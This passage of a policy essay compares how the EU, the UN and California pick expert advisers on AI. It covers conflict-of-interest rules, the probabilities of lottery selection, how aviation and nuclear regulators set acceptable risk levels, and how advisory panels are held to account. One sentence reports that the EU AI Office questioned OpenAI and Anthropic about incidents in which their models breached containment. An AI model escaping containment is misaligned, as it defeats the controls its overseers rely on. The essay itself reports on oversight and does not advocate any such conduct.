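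The UN's rules limit how many members may share an affiliation, but the EU's don't. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, counted ten of its affiliates among the EU panel's 60 members. The University of Cambridge reported that three current and two former members of one of its research centres had joined, and one of the three, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is the members' choice as chair. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced three members, who are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. A nationality quota counts them under three different countries, although colleagues at one institute may think more alike than three Europeans from different countries.

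Members serve two-year terms, and the Commission can reappoint them with no stated limit on the number of terms. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. All 60 terms end together in 2028, when the Commission that chose these members will still be in office, so members who want a second term have a reason not to displease it. To fill a vacancy, the Commission first uses a reserve list of qualified candidates from the original call. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a fresh call for each vacancy, because the best person for a new problem may not have applied two years earlier.

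### Which ties to AI companies count

Under the EU regulation, a member may not be an employee of an AI provider, or in a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence". The call omits those last words and applies the ban from the day of application. Read literally, it would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, because that is a contract with a provider. The regulation's wording is more sensible, but it requires the Commission to decide which contracts could affect a member's independence.

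The ban covers only current ties. To assess past ones, the Commission requires every candidate to complete a declaration of interests, and it publishes the declarations of those it appoints. Candidates must list jobs, consultancy, advisory boards and research support from the past five years, as well as current shareholdings, patents and the interests of close relatives. Declaring an interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. Commission staff decide whether a conflict exists, and if so they can reject the candidate or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, could therefore join the panel in 2026.

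The ban is difficult to apply to people who test models for a living. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. The companies gave it access to their models and let it use them for free, for research as well as evaluations. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from frontier developers for evaluations. A METR employee has a contract with METR, not OpenAI, so the ban, read literally, does not apply. But an independent tester whom OpenAI pays by the hour for the same work has a contract with a provider and is probably ineligible.

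The ban therefore depends on who signed the contract, even though the risk comes from evaluators' reliance on developers. An evaluator who has never taken a fee still knows that they cannot work if the developer withdraws access. The declaration form covers more of this risk because it requires candidates to declare support, expressly including non-monetary support, both to themselves and to their organisation. METR staff would have to list the free model use, and the Commission could then exclude them from questions about a particular developer. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR, so the Commission evidently does not consider a background in evaluation disqualifying.

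Zenner thinks this is right. He wanted the panel to include independent evaluators because they know how to uncover dangerous capabilities from outside the companies, and he argued that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry. He considers this acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the whole group is impartial. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) took the opposite view before the Commission wrote its rules. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who says a conflict of interest must be eliminated because it "cannot be managed". The council also warned that companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened that year in a case about a medicine.

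Experts on the EU's medical device panels may not have a financial interest in the device industry or in a notified body (a private company that certifies devices), according to the European Medicines Agency's *Medical device expert panels*. The AI panel's rules do not ban financial ties to evaluators. This matters little while evaluators are a few non-profits, but California is about to license private auditors of AI models, and a panel member on an auditor's payroll could recommend tests that her employer sells. Extending the ban to paid auditing firms would address this with little downside, provided it did not also exclude non-profit testers, of whom there are few.

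In the autumn of 2026, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had breached containment, and panel members supplied some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). A member whose employer needs access to those companies' models would have had something to lose by asking difficult questions.

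Company employees can still advise the Commission through a separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from industry, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The Commission does not apply the panel's standard to everyone it appoints. In June 2026, four campaign groups asked it to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, partly because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI*, 2026).

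### Forty names for the UN General Assembly

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI and reports once a year. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years.

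The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. That is about 65 for each seat. The selectors had to weigh expertise against geography, gender and countries' levels of development, and consider governments' nominees. They could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees.

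UN Secretary-General António Guterres published his list of panel members on 4 February 2026. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, he described an "independent review" of the candidates by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The reviewers may have been scrupulous, but they were not outsiders, because all three organisations are UN bodies and the head of the digital office reports to the Secretary-General. Staff from the same three bodies now serve as the panel's secretariat, which the UN says does not direct the scientific work.

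Member states had about a week to study the list before the members' terms began on 12 February. The United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

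The American representative objected to having a panel at all, calling it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. That complaint is partly justified, because the UN's public account lists the selection criteria but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, a Russian expert on AI regulation. Its representative said that he had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest.

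States could not express these objections separately in a single vote. An earlier draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) had asked the Secretary-General for a "closed list". The final text dropped the word "closed", but states still voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine had doubts about one person but could register them only by abstaining on the whole list, and the United States voted against a list that included two Americans. Mexico's representative regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on the list as a whole. Voting this way makes sense because regional balance would soon break down if governments could strike out individual names, and powerful states would probably strike out their critics. But it also makes the Assembly's approval weak evidence that anyone examined a particular member.

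The draft resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final version requires disclosure at nomination and throughout the term. But it does not ban ties to AI companies or require the UN to publish the disclosures. The members include people from the private sector and from governments, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington.

While governments were negotiating the resolution, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a main committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The Secretary-General would draw up the list after open nominations, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. Each of four working groups below the committee could include up to three experts with industry ties. The council could examine 20 candidates more closely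 than all 193 member states can examine 40, but each council member would have more room to bargain over names.

The UN panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Bengio is also a member of the EU panel. One scientist can serve both panels well, but if they give the same advice, governments should not assume that they reached it independently.

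### Four advisers chosen by a governor

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, simply named four experts to advise on an executive order about AI. He announced them on 23 September 2026, two weeks after he signed the law on licensed auditors. They are to help with recommendations on placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies, an emergency shutoff for models and which incidents companies must report. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) mentions no applications, fixed terms or confirmation vote.

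The four are well qualified. Jason Goldman led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and later became the White House's first chief digital officer. Alondra Nelson was acting director of the White House science office. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield helped devise the idea of licensed private regulators that California's auditor scheme draws on.

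The list also shows the weakness of direct choice. Three of the four held their federal posts under Democratic presidents, and Newsom is a Democrat. Hadfield probably knows more about licensed verifiers than almost anyone, but a governor who wanted to hear the case against them would have needed to invite someone else too. A governor may properly take advice from whomever he likes, and voters know who made the choice, but they can't do much about it because term limits oblige Newsom to leave office in January 2027. The method was quick and may be good enough for a small group that writes recommendations, but it would be a poor way to staff a body that decided which models companies could sell.

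### What a legislature has to decide

| Choice | EU Scientific Panel | UN scientific panel | California's advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Experts apply | Experts apply, and governments may nominate | The governor |
| Who selects | The Commission | The Secretary-General, after review by three UN bodies | The governor |
| Who confirms | Nobody | The General Assembly, in one vote on the list | Nobody |
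| Quotas | One to three members per EU or associated country, with four-fifths of seats for these countries | At most two members per nationality or affiliation | None announced |
| Term | Two years | Three years | None announced |
| Renewal | Allowed, with no stated limit | Not mentioned in the resolution | None announced |
| Current ties to AI companies | Banned | Allowed if disclosed | No rule announced |

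Of the three, only the UN involves a second institution in choosing members. The directly elected European Parliament does not vote on the EU panel's members, though it can question the Commission about them. Appointment can be split in two ways. One body can propose names that another must approve, as when the US President nominates the FAA Administrator and the Senate confirms, or several bodies can each fill some of the seats. Either arrangement prevents a single politician from packing the panel, but it causes delay and sometimes leads to a trade in which each side accepts the other's weak candidate.

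Dividing the seats among several appointers protects a panel from industry control less than it may appear to. Suppose a minister, a parliamentary committee and a scientific academy each appoint five members of a 15-member panel, and 30 per cent of qualified experts have ties to AI companies. The minister favours the industry and appoints five people with ties. The other two appointers ignore ties, so each of their ten appointees has a 30 per cent chance of having them. There is about a 62 per cent chance that at least three of those ten will have ties, enough to make a majority of eight with the minister's five. Dividing the seats is an effective safeguard only if the other appointers try to avoid ties, or if each appointer needs the others' consent.

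### Drawing names from a pool

A legislature could also replace appointment with a public draw from a pool of qualified people certified by an independent office. If 600 of the 2,000 people in the pool had company ties, people with such ties would fill 30 per cent of the seats on average.

If members are drawn at random from a pool in which 30 per cent are tied, a five-member panel has about a 16 per cent chance of a majority of tied members. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or about 13 per cent, because there are ten ways to choose their seats. The chances of four and five add about 3 percentage points. The same method gives about 5 per cent for a 15-member panel, which needs eight tied members for a majority, and less than 0.1 per cent for a panel of 60, like the EU's. The chance falls because a larger panel is more likely to resemble the pool.

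Choosing panel members by lottery guards against a biased appointer but not against a biased profession. A minister who wanted a friendly panel and faced no rules could fill all 15 seats from the 600 experts with ties, while the chance of a random draw doing so is less than one in 50 million. But if 60 per cent of the pool had ties, a randomly drawn 15-member panel would have a majority with ties about 79 per cent of the time. Enlarging the panel to 60 members would raise that to more than 90 per cent.

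Nobody knows which of these pools is more realistic for AI. The Irish council's letter quotes Jonathan Kanter, a senior American antitrust official, who said that in many fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". The council still thought the Commission would have little trouble finding impartial experts, because European governments already fund excellent academics. If Kanter is right, the council was optimistic. Ties also don't always produce bias. The calculation counts a researcher who once took a company's grant as tied, even if she is one of its harshest critics.

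A pure lottery has other defects. If 2 per cent of the pool are specialists in biological weapons, a 15-member panel will have none of them about 74 per cent of the time. The office could hold a separate draw for each field, but some fields may have few candidates, most of whom may have worked with developers. Repeated draws also increase risk. If the office draws a new panel every two years, and each draw has a 5 per cent chance of producing a panel on which most members have ties to developers, the chance of this happening at least once in twenty years is about 40 per cent.

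A lottery also changes who is accountable for the panel. Members chosen by lot owe their seats to nobody and have no reason to please a minister, but if the panel makes a disastrous mistake, no politician has to explain why those people were on it. Responsibility moves to whoever defined the pool, and that definition can determine who holds a majority on the panel. Suppose the office requires hands-on experience with frontier models, which sounds reasonable, and this removes 1,000 of the 1,400 people without ties but none of the 600 with them. The tied share of the pool rises from 30 to 60 per cent, and the chance of a tied majority on a 15-member panel rises from 5 to 79 per cent, even though the draw itself is still fair. Legislators who adopt a lottery should therefore write the eligibility rules themselves, or at least vote on them.

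The selection rules could also cap members with company ties at, say, four of the 15, and require a redraw for any beyond that. Members with ties could then never form a majority, whatever the makeup of the pool. Somebody would still have to decide whether an evaluator who relies on free access to a company's models has such a tie.

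## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

However a legislature chooses the members of an AI panel, they cannot determine from their tests how much risk the public should bear. Even engineering standards that appear to settle this by calculation can depend on human judgment. The people who set the best-known one, aviation's target for catastrophic failures of one in a billion flight hours, made several decisions to arrive at it.

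### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

British officials worked out a limit on how often aircraft systems should cause severe accidents while certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA recounts their reasoning in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that systems such as flight controls and electrical power caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that the systems on a new aircraft should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours.

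Checking that total would require analysing every system on the aircraft together, which the officials found impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided the allowance of one in ten million equally among them, giving each a limit of one in a billion.

| Step | Figure | Measurement or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of severe accidents | 1 per million flight hours | Measurement, rounded |
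| Share caused by systems | 10 per cent | Measurement, roughly estimated |
| Limit for systems on new aircraft | 1 per 10 million hours | Choice |
| Catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft | 100 | Assumption |
| Equal shares for each condition | 1 per billion hours | Choice |

The European Joint Aviation Authorities' *System Design and Analysis*, an older text with the same derivation, acknowledges that the hundred conditions were assumed "arbitrarily". It justifies the limit for new aircraft on the grounds that it "seems reasonable" not to allow their systems a worse record than systems in earlier aircraft had. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, in the trade magazine Vertical, instead says that aircraft had about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and that regulators chose the target to improve on that. Both accounts reach the same number, but the first treats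 it as preserving the existing level of safety and the second as requiring a fourfold improvement.

The unit used to measure risk is also a choice. Vertical favours measuring risk per hour because time exposed to a risk "relates best to our lives". But many accidents happen during take-off and landing, so a passenger on a one-hour flight runs more risk per hour than one crossing an ocean.

The target also allows more risk than its wording suggests. The FAA's rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the agency defines as not expected to happen in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. Suppose airlines fly 5,000 aircraft of one model for 3,000 hours a year over 25 years, or 375 million hours. A failure condition that only just meets the target has about a 31 per cent chance of occurring at least once in that time. If all hundred conditions only just met it,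 the fleet would have nearly 40 such accidents on average. The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and it also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

How engineers classify a failure matters as much as the target failure rate. The FAA allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, so the system had to meet a far easier target.

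Congress did not vote on any of these figures. It told the FAA to set minimum standards, and the FAA wrote "extremely improbable" into its rule. The one-in-a-billion figure appears in guidance, which does not have the force of law. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. That is a fair defence for airliners, since passengers have had decades to object, but an AI panel would have no such record.

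### How nuclear regulators set their goals

American regulators made a similar choice for nuclear power more openly. In 1954 Congress required reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public but did not define it. The job of defining it passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has up to five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes the commission's search for a definition.

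After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the commission's advisory committee of reactor experts recommended numerical safety goals, and it proposed a trial set in 1980. According to the history, setting these criteria was a "predominantly social and political task", distinct from the technical one of estimating a reactor's risk. The committee proposed spending up to $1 million on a safety improvement for each delayed cancer death it would prevent, and $5 million for each early death. It also wanted to count many deaths in one accident somewhat more heavily than the same number spread over many accidents. Physicists have no special authority on how much to spend to prevent a death or how much extra weight to give large accidents.

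Other proposals from informed people differed widely. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested that a reactor should add no more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death for any individual. Chauncy Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, would have tolerated 1 in 10,000 but wanted designers to aim for 1 in 100 million. Two specialists at General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed two alternative limits, 100 and 0.1 eventual cancer deaths, for accidents with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor. The choice between these limits, a thousandfold apart, depended on how cautious a policy one wanted, not on any discovery about reactors.

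The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held two workshops in 1981 for industry, public interest groups and academics, published draft safety goals for comment in 1982, and tried out a revised version from 1983. The commissioners adopted the goals in 1986. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should not exceed 0.1 per cent of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. A parallel goal covers cancer. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year at the time, so the accident goal allowed a risk of roughly one in two million a year. Many industry commenters had wanted 1 per cent, which would have allowed ten times as much risk.

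According to the NRC, the commissioners' policy statement was not a regulation, so the goals were not binding. It did influence later guidance, including on when to require improvements at existing plants. Congress did not vote on the statement, but the commissioners answered to elected politicians more visibly than the British officials had. Their 1982 draft valued safety improvements at $1,000 for each man-rem (a unit of a population's total radiation dose) they would avert. Anyone could comment on that figure, and a President who disliked it could nominate different commissioners as terms ended.

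The goals left out sabotage because the commission thought there was no basis for measuring its risk. It promised to keep that risk very low by other means. AI regulators could not leave out deliberate misuse, which accounts for much of the danger.

A clear safety goal also needs a reliable estimate of the risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of nuclear safety regulation, points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The original calculations made an accident about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar, but some recalculation cut the ratio to two. If a risk limit had fallen within that range, whether either plant met it would have depended on which calculation the regulator believed.

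### Whether facts can be separated from decisions

Many reformers would let politicians decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the measurements to experts. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, defends licensed private verifiers on this ground, arguing that they could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 supports separating factual questions about risk from the decision about whether to accept it. The company argued that rival models could do what had alarmed the government, and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complained that there was "no neutral way to settle it". But whether rival models had the same ability is a factual question, and a trusted tester could have answered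 it in days without deciding whether Fable 5 should stay on sale.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl calls the insulation of AI testing from politics "fanciful". He observes that vaccines are safe but that "the facts have not protected them from politics", and adds that Freedman proposes nothing that would protect AI testing either.

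The vaccine example shows that good evidence doesn't end a political fight, but not that the fight would go better without it, since any parent, judge or later government can still check the trials. Scholl's comparison is more worrying for AI because vaccine safety rests on large trials and decades of use, while tests of AI models are new. A politician who wants to dismiss a verifier's report will often find a respectable scientist who doubts the method. Hadfield and Freedman accept in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance cannot do everything governments can.

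The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists who decide how much evidence is enough must weigh the harm of being wrong in each direction. Testers would face this problem even if politicians left them alone. For example, requiring more evidence before declaring a chemical dangerous protects its makers from false alarms, but makes it more likely that a real danger to other people is missed.

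Suppose a law allows a model's safeguards to fail on no more than 1 in 200 attempts, and a panel passes any model that gets through a fixed number of attempts without a failure. The panel needs 139 attempts without a failure to be 50 per cent confident that the model meets the standard, and 919 to be 99 per cent confident.

In a test of 139 attempts, a model whose safeguards fail twice as often as the law allows has about a 25 per cent chance of passing. In a test of 919 attempts, its chance is about 1 in 10,000. But the longer test also fails more good models. A model whose safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, five times better than the law requires, has a 13 per cent chance of failing the short test and a 60 per cent chance of failing the long one. By choosing the length of the test, the panel decides whether the public or the developer bears most of the errors, even though the law is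 the same in both cases.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had answered an earlier version of this argument in 1956. He thought scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. A panel could do this by reporting "no failures in 600 attempts" and leaving the minister to judge. Douglas replied that judgements enter earlier, when scientists choose methods and describe what they see. She cited studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers years apart and counted different numbers of tumours. AI testers must also judge borderline cases, such as whether a safeguard has failed if a model gives half of a dangerous recipe and then refuses to continue.

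Freedman's separation can be worth having even if it is incomplete. A legislature can reduce the panel's hidden discretion by setting the required confidence along with the risk level, and by requiring the panel to publish its rule for borderline cases before testing starts. The remaining judgements will be smaller, and critics will be able to find them.

### Advisers who widen the choice and advisers who press one

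In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. gave advisers a way to handle the judgements that remain. He distinguished issue advocates, who try to narrow a decision to the option they favour, from honest brokers, who try to expand or clarify the options. He objected mainly to experts who present a political preference as something science requires, not to advocacy itself.

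If a company wanted to release a model that helps hackers and has imperfect safeguards, an expert panel acting as an advocate would tell the minister to block the release. A panel acting as a broker would explain what is likely to happen if the company releases the model to everyone now, releases it only to vetted security firms, or spends three months repairing the safeguards first. It would also explain what people who want to use the model would lose under each option. The minister could not then claim that the experts had left no alternative.

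In 1980 the nuclear committee acted much like a broker. It offered its goals as a first step and a focus for discussion. It proposed an upper limit on risk that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for, which left room to debate the levels in between.

A menu of options can mislead, though, if a panel surrounds the option it prefers with absurd ones. Pielke thought a diverse committee could present options better than any individual, because members with different views are more likely to notice a missing one. Presenting options also suits only a panel that advises. A certifier has to approve or refuse the model, so someone must decide the acceptable level of risk before it starts work, or the certifier will set that level case by case.

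### Who sets the level for AI now

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but does not define how much is too much. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to help companies comply, and the European Commission endorsed it in 2025. Companies that sign the code write their own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, then judge whether their models meet them. The Commission's AI Office can challenge the result.

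The same Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The European Parliament and national governments voted for those bans, so elected politicians set the acceptable level of risk at zero for those uses. They can decide such questions when the choice is easy to describe.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not set a probability at which a risk becomes "material." Each large developer sets its own thresholds in a framework it publishes, and the state can seek penalties if the developer breaks them. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's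 RAISE Act also relies on plans that developers write themselves.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly define dangerous abilities rather than probabilities of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets "High" and "Critical" levels for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause may make commercial sense, but it lets the least careful competitor influence how much risk the public bears.

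Starr, the utilities' researcher, made the best argument for letting companies choose. A meltdown ruins an expensive reactor, so he reasoned that its owner may have a financial reason to make it safer than the public would require. Even he wanted the NRC to set requirements for equipment that protects the neighbours but not the plant, such as the containment building. AI safeguards against misuse also mostly protect other people rather than the developer's product. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the model is undamaged. The developer may lose customers or a lawsuit, but most of the damage falls on others, so Starr's argument gives little reason to let AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

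### Putting the choice to the public

The most direct alternative is for parliament to vote on the level of acceptable risk. An agency could draw up several levels, with estimates of what each would prevent and cost, and the minister would put one to a vote, so the public would know whom to blame. But legislators often prefer not to know the number. Congress left "adequate protection" undefined in 1954, and Majone noted that delegation lets politicians disguise their responsibility. Requiring legislators to approve a level before an AI panel could start work would make it harder for them to avoid the question.

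A parliament could first ask a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen to resemble the population hear from experts, discuss the subject over several sessions and make recommendations. In Ireland, IPPOSI, an alliance of patient organisations, scientists and industry, convened a 24-person jury of this kind on AI in health care from September to December 2024. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jury made 25 recommendations and called for strong legislation and regulation. Its members described the technology as "a defining opportunity for Ireland", but said that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans".

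The jury told politicians what kind of oversight informed people wanted, but it did not choose a level of risk, such as how many wrong diagnoses would be tolerable in exchange for shorter waiting lists. Its effect on policy is also hard to see. The government did not organise the jury, and no law required a minister to answer it. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI later called for a citizens' assembly on the subject, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report. The committee was still asking in June 2026, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties.

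Small assemblies are also a poor way to measure opinion. If 24 people were a simple random sample, a 50–50 split among them would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A project in French-speaking Switzerland combined an assembly with a survey to get around this. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 citizens who met in November 2025 and made 20 proposals, and on a survey of 734 residents. The same calculation gives a margin of about 15 points for 40 people and under 4 for 734. The survey can show what the public thinks before studying the subject, and the assembly can show what people conclude afterwards.

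A citizens' assembly differs from a meeting of interested parties. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event in 2026 at which 99 participants formed a "stakeholder assembly" and called for a citizens' assembly. People who attend because they have a stake in AI can contribute useful knowledge, but they are likely to differ from everyone else on how much risk is worth taking.

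One Irish assembly did lead to a change in the law. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion rules, a parliamentary committee took up the recommendation, and voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum the next year. Parliament had set up the assembly and promised to consider its report. Without such a commitment, a citizens' assembly on AI would probably have no more influence than a petition.

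Members of a citizens' assembly could judge whether a model should add noticeably to the risks they already live with, or how many safe releases they would delay to stop one dangerous one. Few people have a considered view on whether a safeguard should fail once in 200 attempts or once in 2,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on a comparison with everyday risks, setting reactor deaths against deaths from ordinary accidents. The expert panel could translate the assembly's answer into test requirements. Parliament would then vote on the result, because the assembly disbands afterwards and voters can't dismiss its members.

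Parliament should also have to vote again on the level of risk it accepts. The FAA could keep the Concorde figures for half a century because airliners had a good record under them. Nobody knows yet what record AI models will have, so a law could make the approved level expire after three years unless Parliament renewed it.

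## How a panel is made to explain its advice

After parliament votes on a level of risk, the panel applies it to one model after another, and voters need a way to check that work before the members' terms end. Refusing to reappoint a member comes late and doesn't correct the finding that prompted the refusal, so legislatures have added other tools, which catch different mistakes.

| Tool | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
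|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Errors that outside experts can spot | Findings based on evidence that outsiders may not see |
| Recorded dissent | A false impression that the members agreed | A danger that no member noticed |
| Open meetings | Pressure applied during the discussion | Pressure applied beforehand |
| Duty to respond | Advice that an agency would otherwise ignore | A refusal with plausible but mistaken reasons |
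| Audit | Missed deadlines, missing records, undeclared interests | Poor scientific judgement |
| Legislative hearings | An agency's inaction, or a bad law | Technical errors that legislators do not recognise |
| Review by courts | Breaches of statute and unexplained decisions | A lawful, well-explained mistake |

Some of these tools depend on others. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must explain any important departure from its scientific committee's advice. The committee recommended cutting the annual limit on fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 13 or 14, but in 2006 the EPA kept it at 15. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the limit back because the agency had not adequately explained its choice, and in 2012 the EPA lowered it to 12. The court could demand a better explanation, without deciding what level was safe, because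 the advice was public and the statute required the EPA to respond to it.

### Letters about nuclear reactors

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has up to 15 members, mostly engineers and scientists, who advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in public letters. In 1956 the committee told the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, that too little was known to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld the report and allowed construction to begin. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications, except where they are classified. The reactor's core partly melted in 1966, without serious harm to the public.

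When a company applies to build a reactor today, NRC staff evaluate the design, and a subcommittee questions both the staff and the company, mostly in open session. The full committee then agrees on a letter to the NRC, and members who disagree can attach comments under their own names. The NRC's executive director usually replies in writing, stating which recommendations the staff accept, and both letters are public. The commissioners may still license a reactor despite the committee's published objections.

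The committee sometimes finds problems that others have missed. In March 2020 it warned that, in some accidents, water with too little boron could flow back into the core of a small reactor designed by NuScale. Boron absorbs neutrons, so too little of it could let the chain reaction restart. NuScale changed the design, and the committee endorsed it that summer while listing open questions.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum that the statute requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. A President cannot repeal a statute by order, so the committee still has to report on each application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. In late 2025 it reviewed TerraPower's plan for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The order puts other work at risk, such as reviews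 of licence renewals. The NRC refers these to the committee under its own rules and could stop doing so without asking Congress.

The order is reasonable in that reviews take time and a committee adds little by examining the tenth reactor of a design it already knows. Reactor accidents are so rare that it will take many years to learn from them whether the narrower reviews made plants less safe. But somebody now has to decide what is novel before the committee has examined the design. The FAA misjudged MCAS partly because Boeing presented it as a minor addition, and an AI panel restricted to novel issues would similarly depend on how the developer described its new model.

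### Votes on medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives on some of the products it regulates. It publishes briefing papers at least two working days before a meeting. Company scientists and FDA reviewers present their evidence, members of the public speak, and the committee usually votes. Members vote at the same moment by pressing buttons, so that nobody can follow a senior colleague, then state and explain their votes aloud. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice, but within 90 days it must tell those affected what it has decided or why it has not decided, and it must document its rationale.

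Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*, measured how often the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees. They reviewed the public documents for every committee meeting in those eight years and compared the recommendations from the 376 meetings where members voted with the FDA's eventual actions. The FDA departed from the recommendation in 22 per cent of cases, or about 83, and in three-quarters of those it was more restrictive than the committee. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided and when the meeting concerned a safety problem rather than a new approval.

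A later study of drug committees from 2010 to 2021 found a different pattern for approvals. The FDA approved 97 per cent of the drugs that committees favoured and about a third of those they opposed (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023). Part of the difference may come from timing, because a company whose drug the FDA refuses can return with more data and succeed. Neither study shows whether the FDA or its committees were right. An agreement rate of 78 per cent could mean that the FDA defers to its committees, or that both interpret the evidence in the same way.

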